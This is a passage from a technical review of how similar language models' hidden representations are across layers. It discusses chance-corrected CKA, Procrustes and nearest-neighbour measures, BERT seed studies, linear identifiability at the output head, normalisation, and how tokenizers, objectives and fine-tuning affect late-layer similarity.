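Picking the best match among many layers also inflates scores, because a deeper model has more chances of a lucky match. The shuffled versions have to go through the same search, which means applying one shuffle to all layers of a model, taking the best score, and repeating with a new shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure for all its measures.

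With this correction, much of the apparent rise in similarity with model scale disappeared. Across 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, compared on 1,024 captioned images, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. It stayed near 0.85 for mutual k-NN, as expected, because the chance level of mutual k-NN is k / (n − 1) and does not depend on width. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

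Gröger and colleagues did not examine how similarity between two language models changes with depth, so their result is not direct evidence about final layers. It does make a fall in plain CKA less trustworthy than a fall in shared neighbours. In image networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separate training runs approached 1 as width increased, and did so sooner in early layers. If language models behave similarly, a pair of narrow models will show a steeper decline in CKA with depth than a pair of wide ones.

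### Can the measures detect a real difference?

A measure should stay near zero when nothing is shared, and it should also react when something important changes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* tests the second property on the last layer of BERT. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt removed principal components, starting with the directions that account for the least variance. They noted when the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two BERT models with different seeds. To see how much useful information was left, they also trained a probe to tell whether a film review is positive.

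| Measure | Components removed before the change exceeds the difference between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

The layer has 768 dimensions, so removing 97% of the components leaves about 23. Measured by linear CKA, the remaining components are no further from the full layer than the same layer in a model trained with a different seed. Yet the probe's accuracy, which was 80% before the removal, has fallen more than halfway to the 50% expected from guessing.

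The threshold depends on how much the seeds differ. If the last layers of two seeds are far apart, a researcher has to delete a lot before the damage exceeds that distance. The 97% therefore reflects both CKA's insensitivity to small components and the distance between seeds. This also complicates the comparison between measures, because each measure gives its own distance between seeds.

The other test used five pairs of BERT seeds. It assumed that a good measure should place layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model. Linear CKA did so for layers 4 and 10, three layers away, while Procrustes alignment needed a gap of four or five layers. Projection-weighted canonical correlation failed at every gap, placing layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model.

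The test assumes that different seeds learn similar layers, so CKA's success in it isn't evidence that they do. Ding and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by checking the measures against behaviour. Probe accuracy changed a lot with depth and only a little with the seed, which supports treating depth as the larger difference. Across their benchmarks, Procrustes alignment performed consistently well, while CKA and canonical correlation each had clear weaknesses. On one set of models, no measure predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance.

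### Untrained models and the embedding layer

Comparing untrained models shows how much similarity exists before any learning. Usama and Chang's 14 models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from the shared architecture, and that training makes models less similar.

Chance could explain part of the higher similarity between untrained models. The study used the plain formula with 800 problems, and random weights probably spread the variance over more directions than training does, which raises the chance level. But untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours, 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained models. With five neighbours out of 799 other problems, chance would give only about 0.006, so the untrained models do group problems in similar ways.

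Untrained models may agree with one another because each attends almost equally to every token. The vector at the last position then resembles an average over the words of the problem, so problems that share many words end up close together in every untrained model. Trained models may score lower on agreement if they replace this average with something more useful.

Results for images suggest the opposite. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared image encoders using CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only shared nearest neighbours. Encoders with random weights scored below 0.01, while trained encoders of very different designs agreed substantially. They conclude that the agreement comes from learning rather than architecture.

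Both studies measured shared neighbours, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the difference. The inputs may matter more. Text reuses the same tokens, so two questions about trains can have many in common, while two photographs of trains rarely have identical patches. An untrained language model's representations can also reflect the typical wording and length of each benchmark. A score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for the same models and inputs.

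Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.000 for the embedding layer, which seems to contradict the claim that early layers are the most alike. This result more likely comes from reading only the last token of each prompt than from the models' different vocabularies, which is their explanation. If every prompt ends with the same token, such as the marker that closes the user's message, its embedding is identical for all 800 problems. Subtracting the mean then leaves a matrix of zeros, so CKA is zero divided by zero, which code often turns into 0 by adding a tiny constant to the denominator.

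An exact zero is hard to explain unless every prompt ends in the same token. If the last tokens varied, both models would group together the prompts that end in a question mark, and the score would be well above zero even with different tokenizers. Unrelated random embeddings would also score above zero under the plain formula. Usama and Chang don't state which token their prompts end with, so this is an inference. Still, the zero is poor evidence that embedding layers differ. Later layers don't have this problem because attention has by then brought in information from the rest of the prompt.

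### Similar hidden states, different predictions

Even a perfectly calibrated score may miss what a late layer does. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave a single model the same word in two contexts, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" as a place to deposit money. They measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states at every layer. They also applied the output head to each state (the logit lens) and computed the KL divergence between the resulting predictions.

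The cosine distance peaked in the middle of all three models and then decreased. Its values for words with unrelated meanings were:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The predictions diverged increasingly over the same layers. In GPT-2, the KL divergence rose from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. The two senses of a word thus looked more alike in the late layers, where the model's predictions for them differed most.

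To check that the late states still carried the distinction, Scott and colleagues took the word's hidden state from one sentence and inserted it into the other. In late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the sentence the state came from. This is partly expected, because few layers remain to change the prediction. They had also selected word pairs with clearly different predictions, so a large divergence at the end was guaranteed. The new result is that the cosine distance shrinks as the predictions diverge.

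Rogue dimensions may contribute to the shrinking distance between the two senses, since they push the cosine similarity between any two tokens towards 1 and the coordinates were not standardised to correct for this. Scott and colleagues argue against this explanation because other studies of decoders found that hidden states are most crowded together in the middle layers, where the two senses were furthest apart. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that the distortion in GPT-2 was strongest in the last layers. Standardising the coordinates would show how much of the decrease remains.

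In Qwen, the distance rose again steeply at the last layer. Scott and colleagues suggest that this may reflect preparation for the output head.

The study shows that a small distance between hidden states does not guarantee similar predictions. Each comparison involved only one model, so the study can't show whether two models' final layers agree.

### Which earlier findings hold under another measure?

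Layers tend to match at a similar relative depth under several different measures. Wolfram and Schein found this with nearest neighbours, and the 2020 comparison of ten models found it with CKA. The test on BERT seeds supports it with both CKA and Procrustes alignment, though Procrustes separates layers less finely.

The finding that models agree more on hard problems than on easy ones also holds across similarity measures. Usama and Chang found a gap of 0.067 with linear CKA, 0.061 with shared neighbours, 0.054 with SVCCA and 0.091 with a non-linear version of CKA. The two groups of problems were about equally large, at 201 and 224, so the number of inputs can't have created the gap. They report the much larger drop after the "decision" layer only with plain linear CKA, which is vulnerable to large coordinates and to chance levels that change with depth.

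In Wu and Khosla's models, whether similarity declined with depth depended on the measure, so we can't conclude that it generally declines. Rankings of which families have the most similar last layers are unreliable for the same reason.

Several other results still need a second measure:

- The growing difference between BERT seeds in the second half of the network comes from distances that Ren and colleagues did not scale by each layer's spread.
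- The high similarity between the early and middle layers of Pythia models comes from CKA over token positions, where a giant value at the first token could raise it.
- The flat curve in Wolfram and Schein's 24 models comes from nearest neighbours, which have a low chance level but may still reflect rogue dimensions in late layers.
- The sharp drop in the last few layers of small models from different families comes from debiased CKA. Reshuffling the inputs ruled out chance as the source of the similarity before the drop, but not large coordinates or a change in the read-out point as the cause of the drop itself.

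One experiment could address most of these doubts by leaving out the first token, reading every layer before the final normalisation, standardising the coordinates, and plotting calibrated CKA and mutual k-NN against depth for the same pairs of models. If both curves still fell at the last layer, the measurement would no longer be a likely explanation.

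## Does the output head explain the difference?

Each model learns its own output head, which could make final layers differ in two ways. Two models may represent the same information in different coordinates without hurting either model's predictions, because each head adapts to its own model's coordinates. Or the last few layers may perform computations that are useful only for one model's vocabulary and head, in which case the information itself differs.

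Different coordinates can explain some of the low similarity scores. Even with different coordinates, though, two models' final layers are still linearly related, and several studies find this relation stronger there than in earlier layers. Some of the evidence also fits the idea that late layers do vocabulary-specific work, but the models in the published comparisons differ in much more than their tokenizers, so the comparisons can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

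### A head can undo a linear map

Suppose a final state is h = (3, 1) and the head's row for "mat" is (2, 1). The logit is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. A second model could hold the same state as (6, 1) and use the row (1, 1), which also gives 7. In general, for any invertible matrix A,

(W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h

so a model with states Ah and head WA⁻¹ makes the same predictions as one with states h and head W. Of the five similarity measures, only linear predictivity is sure to rate two such models as the same.

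Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that two models with identical predictions can differ by no more than a linear map, provided the tokens are diverse enough. Let f(x) be the vector that the head multiplies after the model has read text x. In most decoders this is the final layer after normalisation. Let w_y be the head's row for token y, and d the number of dimensions.

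1. Compare two tokens within one model. The softmax denominator cancels, so log(p(mat) / p(rug)) = (w_mat − w_rug) · f(x).
2. A second model with states f′ and rows w′ gives the same probabilities. Therefore (w_mat − w_rug) · f(x) = (w′_mat − w′_rug) · f′(x) for every text x.
3. Choose d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Put these vectors in the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
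4. Both matrices have inverses, so f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. The matrix A contains only rows of the two heads, so it is the same for every text.

Step 3 requires what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Forming d independent differences takes at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough.

A fine-tuned classifier usually fails this condition. MNLI has three labels, which give only two independent differences between logits, so the outputs of a classifier with a 768-dimensional final state constrain that state in at most two dimensions. This may partly explain why fine-tuning made the deep layers of BERT seeds differ more in the study by Ren and colleagues.

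Even before fine-tuning, BERT has an extra non-linear layer between its last block and its token matrix. The theorem applies to the output of this extra layer, but layer-by-layer studies measure the output of the last block. Two BERT models could therefore make identical predictions even if the outputs of their last blocks are not linearly related.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues extended the theorem in *All or None* (2024) to models of different widths and to models that fail the diversity condition. Only the part of the state that affects the logits has to be linearly related between models, and the rest can differ in any way. Their proof still requires a common vocabulary. They conjecture that something similar holds for the tokens two vocabularies share, but there is no proof yet for pairs such as Llama and Gemma.

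### Nearly equal predictions guarantee much less

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why even well-trained models may fail to match the true distribution of text. The model's width limits which distributions it can express, and a softmax gives some probability to every text, even texts that never occur.

So it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly linear relations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that they need not if the KL divergence is the measure of closeness. Their proof constructs a pair of models:

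1. In the first model, every token's row in the head has the same length ρ, and every final state points closest to the row of its most likely token.
2. In the second model, the same rows belong to different tokens. "Mat" might have "rug" as its neighbour in the first model and "seven" in the second.
3. Each state in the second model lies at the same angle to its most likely token's row as before. The two models therefore agree on the top token but disagree about the runners-up.
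4. As ρ grows, the top token takes nearly all the probability. The runners-up then hardly count towards the KL divergence.

When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulated pair, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related states, stayed at or below 0.001.

This is a worst case, because language is often uncertain. If "mat" and "rug" are both plausible, two models with a small KL divergence between them must assign similar probabilities to both. The models have the most freedom to differ on tokens that are implausible in every context they see.

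They also report a natural example, in which they trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final state on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were far from equal. The example shows that equally good models can have different final states, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly equal predictions. Two dimensions also limit how the clusters can be arranged, since ten clusters around a circle can have only two neighbours each.

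A later paper replaces the KL divergence with a stricter measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance as the root mean square difference between two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to sum to zero. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (d · μ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the d directions that the model uses. Close logits thus do guarantee linearly related states. But the guarantee is only strong if the logits differ by little compared with that weakest direction, and the variance of real hidden states is concentrated in a few strong ones.

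A small KL divergence also bounds the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some value τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence at least 23 million, so the bound is correct but useless in practice. The divergence between the Pythia seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues compared was also far from zero on many tokens, so whether their final layers are linearly related has to be measured.

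The 2026 paper also tests distillation on synthetic data and on images. Some students learned by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher, and others by matching its logits.

| Data | Student | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | logits | 99.9% | above 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 |
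| CIFAR-100 | logits | 49.2 to 49.3% | 0.76 to 0.77 |

On the synthetic data, the students that matched logits also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Some of the gap may therefore be due to how well the training worked rather than what a small KL divergence allows. Still, the result suggests that distillation doesn't guarantee even linearly related final states in the two smaller Gemma 2 models.

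### What the final normalisation rules out

The symmetry W A⁻¹ · A h = W h suggests that a model can stretch or shear its final states at will. The final normalisation removes most of this freedom. For RMSNorm, write the step in two parts:

u = √d · h / ‖h‖, and then z = diag(g) u

The vector u always has length √d. The learned gains g then multiply its coordinates one by one, and the head reads z. Now take two models of equal width with identical predictions and a diverse vocabulary:

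1. The identifiability theorem gives z′ = A z for every text.
2. Substituting the gains gives u′ = R u, where R = diag(g′)⁻¹ A diag(g).
3. Both u and u′ have length √d, so R preserves the length of every u that occurs.
4. If the states cover the whole sphere, only a rotation or reflection can do that. Therefore A = diag(g′) R diag(g)⁻¹, with R a rotation or reflection.

The states don't have to cover the sphere. For each state, the condition in step 3 is one linear equation in the entries of the symmetric matrix RᵀR − I, which has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. In 768 dimensions, 295,296 states in sufficiently varied directions force that matrix to be zero. A text of a million tokens has enough states, but if most of them lie in a few directions, they barely constrain R in the others.

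The result rules out sheared coordinates, for example. Suppose model A has gains of 1 and produces the states (1, 1) and (1, −1), which both have length √2. If model B added the second coordinate to the first, its states would be (2, 1) and (0, −1). To get (0, −1) from a vector of length √2, model B needs a gain of 1/√2 on the second coordinate. But then the second coordinate of (2, 1) must be √2 before the gain is applied. That is the vector's full length, so the first coordinate would have to be 0 instead of 2. No choice of gains can produce both states, so model B can't use these coordinates, whatever its head is.

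The same conclusion holds for LayerNorm within the d − 1 dimensions left after it subtracts the mean. The constant it adds makes no difference, because a shifted sphere is no longer centred at zero.

The similarity measure in Nielsen et al. (2025) ignores maps of the same form. It standardises each coordinate and then allows a rotation, although it scales by standard deviations rather than learned gains.

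### Where different coordinates can still lower a score

If two models made identical predictions, their vectors u would differ only by a rotation, so linear CKA between those vectors would be exactly 1. Most studies do not measure CKA between these vectors.

Studies that use z also include the gains. A coordinate with a much larger gain in one model than in the other lowers CKA in the same way as the stretched coordinate in the earlier example, which reduced the score to 0.20.

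Studies that use the raw final layer include the length of each state, and the last layer does differ from earlier layers in how length affects the output. Earlier in the network, a longer hidden state reduces the relative effect of what later blocks add. After the last block nothing more is added, and the final normalisation removes the length, so training puts no direct pressure on two models to produce final states of similar length.

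To see how much this could matter, suppose two models' final states point in identical directions, and these directions average out to zero. Their lengths vary independently, with a standard deviation that is a fraction c of the mean length. Then

CKA = 1 / (1 + c²)²

If the lengths vary by 30% of their mean, CKA is 0.84. At 50% it is 0.64, although the two models could make identical predictions. Mutual k-NN with cosine distance ignores length, so it would still be 1. This may be one reason Wolfram and Schein's nearest-neighbour scores stayed flat up to the last layer while CKA fell sharply in the small test of models from different families.

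Models can still differ in directions that the output head doesn't read. One neuron in GPT-2 medium writes almost entirely into such directions and affects the model's confidence through the normalisation. Two models could use different unread directions for this and still produce the same probabilities.

The usual measures ignore rotations at every layer, so rotations don't belong on this list. If different coordinates make the final layer look less similar than the layers before it, the cause should be lengths, gains or unread directions. Dividing each state by its length and recomputing CKA would be an easy check.

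### Linear maps fit well at the final layer

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem on the four released sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and took hidden states from four depths, the last of which was just before the output head. For every pair of models, they computed SVCCA with 16, 64, 256 and 768 principal components, then averaged over the pairs. The correlation between models was much stronger at the last layer than at the three earlier ones.

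This is nearly the opposite of the claim that final layers differ most. SVCCA weights every retained direction equally, so one very large coordinate can't dominate it, as it can with CKA. Its chance level depends mainly on the number of inputs and components, which were the same at each depth. The main weaknesses are that four depths give only a coarse curve and that the four models share a tokenizer and a developer. The models also have different widths, so the original theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

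Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, extended the test to independently trained models. They fitted an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, from one model's final hidden states to another's, then fed the result to the second model's frozen classifier or output head. Classifiers largely kept their accuracy, and in some pairs the second model's output head could generate text from the first model's states. This compatibility appeared only in the last one or two layers, and Gorbett and Jana interpret it as a property of the output space rather than a sign of shared reasoning.

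However, a middle layer may fail when read through another model's output head because it doesn't yet contain a prediction of the next token. Two middle layers could be very similar and still fail this test, so the result doesn't show that middle layers are less similar.

Even rotations can be enough to align different models' final layers. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) aligned five frozen models from four organisations, including a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of attending back to it. Rotating each model's final-layer vectors brought all five models into a common space. Matching a text's vector in one model to the same text's vector in another succeeded 91 to 93% of the time. The alignment carried over to English sentences of an unfamiliar grammatical form, but failed on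 mathematical and logical notation. It also failed in the middle layers.

If stretching or shearing were the main difference between final layers, rotations alone should have done worse than they did. The failure in the middle layers should be read more cautiously, because a rotation fitted to minimise squared distances will mostly fit the giant values that many models have there. Repeating the test with standardised coordinates would show whether the middle layers really match less well. Retrieval is also an easier test to pass than CKA, because a text's vector only has to be nearer to its counterpart than to the other candidates.

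Wu and Khosla's results are not fully consistent with these, since linear predictivity declined with depth for some of their sets of sentences. But many of their model pairs consist of an encoder and a decoder, and the identifiability theorem gives no reason to expect a linear relation between models that predict different tokens.

The theorem covers only the head's input vector, and as Nielsen and colleagues pointed out in 2025, no comparable result exists for intermediate layers. This makes it hard to explain why final layers differ more than others simply by the head's ability to undo a linear map, because the final layer is the only one where equal predictions limit the difference to a linear map.

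### What the last layers do

Work that is specific to one vocabulary or head would be a different matter, since it could survive any linear alignment. One way to look for it is to read a model's prediction before the last layer. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the output head directly to the hidden state after block ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · LN(h_ℓ))

Applying the output head to an earlier state, as the logit lens does, can work because each block only adds to the residual stream, so the state may already be in roughly the coordinates the head expects. The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, first passes the state through an affine map trained for that layer. If the tuned lens gives the right token at a layer where the logit lens doesn't, the prediction is already there, but later layers still have to put it into a form the head can read. If both fail,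 later layers still have to compute the prediction.

*Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) studies how states approach this final form within one transformer. It measures the cosine between an input's vector at one layer and its vector at the last, without allowing any rotation. In an image transformer, this cosine followed the same trend as CKA, so the layers seem to use nearly the same coordinates. States grew steadily more similar to the final state with depth. When the model was trained on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, states in the last several layers were nearly alike, but when it was trained on the much larger ImageNet, they kept changing up to the end.

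The paper connects this to saturation events, which Geva and colleagues described in 2022. In a saturation event, the model's eventual top prediction appears at an early layer and stays on top in every later layer. The paper proves that similarity to the last layer rises with depth, and shows that rising similarity raises the predicted probability. The proof assumes that the trained network moves its states along the shortest path, which is only roughly true of real networks.

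After saturation, the remaining layers no longer change which token ranks first, but they can still change the probabilities of the others. Two models could therefore differ a lot in their last layers and still agree on the top token.

In 2024, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted and swapped layers in several language models and proposed a more specific account. In their account, inference has four stages: joining word pieces, building features, gathering evidence for candidate tokens, and sharpening the prediction by removing features that no longer help. The last stage fits the increase in suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2 and Pythia.

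Sharpening a distribution over tokens depends on the vocabulary, so models with different vocabularies may have to do it differently. For two seeds with the same vocabulary, the task is much the same. If this causes the drop in the last few layers, the drop should be large between families with different tokenizers and small between seeds.

### Tokenizers and tied heads

The two explanations make different predictions, and existing results can test some of them.

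| Comparison | If only the coordinates differ | If late layers do vocabulary- or head-specific work | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map between final layers | fits well when predictions are close | fits worse across different vocabularies | works well between GPT-2 sizes, and sometimes well enough for text generation between independent models |
| Same tokenizer or different ones | little effect on CKA | a smaller drop in the last few layers with the same tokenizer | two Llama models with one tokenizer show little drop, four pairs from different families a sharp one |
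| Tied or untied head | one rotation should align both the embeddings and the final layers of two tied models | the final layer of a tied model should also adapt to the embeddings | no matched comparison of final layers |

The tokenizer results seem to support vocabulary-specific work as the explanation, but the two Llama models also share training data and ancestry. A cleaner test would be to train several small models on the same text, some with one tokenizer and some with another.

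Models with different seeds but the same vocabulary can do similar work in different coordinates. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) compared the feed-forward weights of BERT models trained from different seeds. The study multiplied the vector v that each neuron adds to the residual stream by the model's embedding matrix E, which gives one number per vocabulary token, and correlated these lists of numbers between seeds. Rotating the whole model by R does not change the numbers, because (Rv) · (Re) = v · e for any token vector e. Layers from different seeds could then be matched, and the study concludes that the matched layers serve similar functions.

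Tying seems to have little effect on the kind of work late layers do, since tied GPT-2 and untied Pythia have similar patterns of prediction and suppression neurons. A tied model can still rotate, but its embeddings and head have to rotate together.

Tying makes the output matrix, which the final states have to fit, also serve as the input embedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compares tied matrices with those of corresponding untied models, using OLMo-1B in one comparison and GPT-Neo and Pythia in the other. It learns a transformation from one matrix to another and averages the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The same pairs could be used to test whether tied and untied models change differently over their last few layers. Comparing seeds would require at least two tied and two untied runs.

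### Training several seeds with one head

The most direct experiment would give every seed the same output head. Researchers would copy an untied head W and the final gains g from a finished model into several new models with different seeds, and freeze them throughout training. Everything before them would train as usual.

If two of these models made identical predictions, the matrices L and L′ in the proof would be the same, so A would be the identity and the models' normalised final states would match number by number without alignment. In practice the predictions will differ, but researchers could still compare the final states directly using cosine similarity.

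Freezing a head may itself change training, so the experiment needs one control group in which each seed trains its own head as usual and another in which each seed has a different frozen head. The main comparison is between models with different frozen heads and models that share one frozen head.

| Effect of the common head | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| CKA rises at the final layer, while linear predictivity was already high and stays there | different coordinates |
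| CKA and linear predictivity both rise in the last few layers | work specific to each head |
| Neither changes | features that differ for another reason, or differences that begin earlier |

The studies most similar to this experiment seem to be on image networks. They aim to let a company replace its model without recomputing the millions of image vectors it has stored. *Stationary Representations* (2024) describes one method, Backward Compatible Training, which trains the new model partly against the old model's frozen classifier and so pulls its states towards the old ones. *CoReS* (2021) instead fixes the classifier from the start. The classifier's rows point to the corners of a regular shape, and each class keeps its place as new classes arrive. An early fixed classifier with all its rows at right angles showed no loss of accuracy.

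Some of these designs wouldn't work for a language model. The simplex, a common choice, has only d + 1 corners in d dimensions, so a model with 768 dimensions could represent only 769 tokens. A head from a trained model avoids this limit and already places related tokens near each other.

Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, found that with a fixed simplex classifier, ordinary training on the correct class aligns only the averages of the states. They had to add a second training objective, which compares examples with one another, to capture more of the structure. This limit would probably matter for language models too. The average state before "mat" might agree across seeds while the states for individual sentences still scatter differently around it, so the experiment should compare states text by text.

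Another test needs no training. The PolyPythias seeds of one size share a tokenizer and a width but have separate heads. Researchers could compute CKA and linear predictivity on the seeds' final layers before normalisation, after dividing each state by its length, and after applying the gains. They could also compare the heads without running any text through the models. If two seeds differ only by a rotation, applying the gains to each head and subtracting its average row should give the same dot product between any two tokens' rows in both seeds.

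## Do features learned for the task explain the difference?

Late layers may hold features useful mainly for the training objective, such as predicting the next token. If several sets of features serve that objective about equally well, models trained separately can learn different sets. Their late layers would then differ even though they perform similarly.

There is good evidence that the training objective shapes what late layers represent. There is weaker evidence that runs with the same objective learn different features, and most of it comes from fine-tuned classifiers and image networks rather than pretrained decoders.

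### Different features or different coordinates?

Suppose two models judge whether film reviews are positive. Model A has a feature that is +1 if the review contains words of praise and −1 if it doesn't. Model B has a feature that is +1 if the last sentence recommends the film and −1 if it doesn't. Half the reviews are positive, each feature gives the correct answer for 90% of both positive and negative reviews, and the two features make their errors independently. Each feature then has a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the correct answer, and

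correlation between A's feature and B's = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The models are equally accurate, but the best linear map from A to B explains only 0.64², or about 41%, of the variance in B's feature. A non-linear map would do no better, because A's feature doesn't record how the review ends. If the models differed only in their coordinates, a linear map would explain all of the variance.

This explanation works only if the objective determines what late layers represent but still allows different sets of features. Evidence for one condition doesn't establish the other.

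### Three objectives, one architecture

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers to predict the next token, predict masked tokens, or translate. They used the same training sentences, architecture and starting weights for all three objectives. They also trained models that differed only in their starting weights, then compared the models layer by layer with projection-weighted canonical correlation, using every token in 5,000 sentences.

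Changing the objective made the hidden states differ much more than changing the starting weights did. Wu and colleagues add that lower layers were more alike between models than higher ones, both in this study and in their own. A change of coordinates can't explain these differences, because canonical correlation ignores invertible linear maps. The measure exaggerated the difference between seeds in the test on BERT, but that doesn't undermine the finding that objectives matter more.

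To measure what information each layer held, Voita and colleagues sorted the hidden states of frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much could be learned about a token from its state's cluster. In the next-token model, states gradually lost information about the current token and gained information about the next one. In the masked model, they first lost information about the token's identity, then recovered it in the top two layers. The translation model lost much less of this information. A separate check of whether a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word gave very similar results.

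The masked and translation models were more similar to each other than to the next-token model. The comparison used only the translation model's encoder, which has no output head of its own. A second network generates the translation from the encoder's states. The next-token and masked models both predict tokens from the same vocabulary, so if fitting a vocabulary were the main influence on hidden states, these two should have been the most similar pair. However, the next-token model uses only earlier tokens, while the other two use the whole sentence, and that may explain the result instead.

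The study is therefore evidence that late features depend on the objective. It is much weaker evidence that runs with the same objective learn different features, since the runs that differed only in starting weights were comparatively similar.

### How much choice does an objective leave?

Training on a narrow objective can leave open which features a model learns. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compared small models trained on one, two or three tasks, including models with no task in common. In layers 4 to 6, average CKA was about 0.85 for models trained on two or three tasks, and clearly lower for models trained on one. Training on more tasks also reduced the variation between seeds. The single-task models were about as accurate as the others, so poor training can't explain why they were less alike.

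The fine-tuned BERT models that Brown and colleagues stitched together are a similar case in language. These models were about equally accurate but had learned to rely on different cues.

Predicting the next token in varied text is more like learning many tasks at once than learning one, because the same weights have to continue recipes, code and arguments. If the result from small models carries over, pretraining should leave less choice of features than a single classification task does. This counts against the explanation for pretrained decoders but doesn't rule it out. Pythia models trained from different seeds disagreed most on rare tokens, which may appear too few times in training to determine which features a model learns.

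### Fine-tuning changes late layers most

Fine-tuning gives a trained model a new objective. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence answers a question, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a film review is positive. They used CKA to compare each fine-tuned model with the original and with the other fine-tuned versions. The top layers changed most. In XLNet, the top layers of each fine-tuned version became very different from every layer of the other fine-tuned versions. In BERT, the film-review task changed the top layers most, perhaps because it was the only task with a single sentence as input.

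These comparisons start from one pretrained model, so they show which layers a new task alters, but not whether separately trained models become less alike. Ren and colleagues tested that with the 25 BERT seeds. After fine-tuning, the largest distance between seeds in layers 7 to 12 doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12, while layers 1 to 6 stayed close. The distances between attention weights hardly changed. Since the distances are in raw units, some of the increase may come from fine-tuning spreading the sentence vectors further apart. A classifier's few labels also leave most of the final state unconstrained, so the increase is weak evidence about models that only predict tokens.

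Ren and colleagues also mapped the last hidden states of one fine-tuned BERT into another's space and passed them to the second model's classifier. On MNLI, accuracy was 76% when they mapped the states with their invertible network, but only 37%, close to guessing, with linear regression. This looks like direct evidence that models from different seeds differ by more than a linear map.

The experiment doesn't establish that a good linear map is impossible. Linear regression finds the best linear prediction, in squared error, of every score that a linear classifier would compute from the second model's states. The first model's own scores are linear in its states, and the two models' predictions should mostly agree because both are accurate. Regression should therefore have preserved much of the accuracy, unless another non-linear step came before the classifier. A more flexible network, which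 didn't have to be invertible, matched the second model's states more closely than the invertible one but reached only 30% accuracy.

### Instruction-tuned decoders

Newer studies of decoders mostly find the same pattern as in BERT. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning, using CKA over individual tokens. The changes were largest in roughly the last tenth of each network, where CKA was about 0.7 to 0.9. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56.

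Wolfram and Schein offer two possible reasons for the change they saw in Gemma-2-9B's late layers on prompts with instructions. Instruction tuning may target functions that the late layers perform, while the early layers handle grammar and other basics that both the base and instruction-tuned versions need. Alternatively, the developers may have trained only the later layers.

Other training methods don't always follow this pattern. *PRISM* (2026) studied three models through mid-training, which is further training on selected data after pretraining, and then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left CKA above 0.998 at every layer. Mid-training changed Granite-3.3 most at the output layer on mathematics problems, while it changed Nemotron-H across its later middle layers. The study used 200 prompts for each type of text, and plain CKA tends to be high with so few inputs, so the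 study could have missed small changes.

Giant activations may cause some of the late drop in token-level CKA. A base model and its fine-tuned version probably share these giant values, which would keep CKA high until the values shrink near the output.

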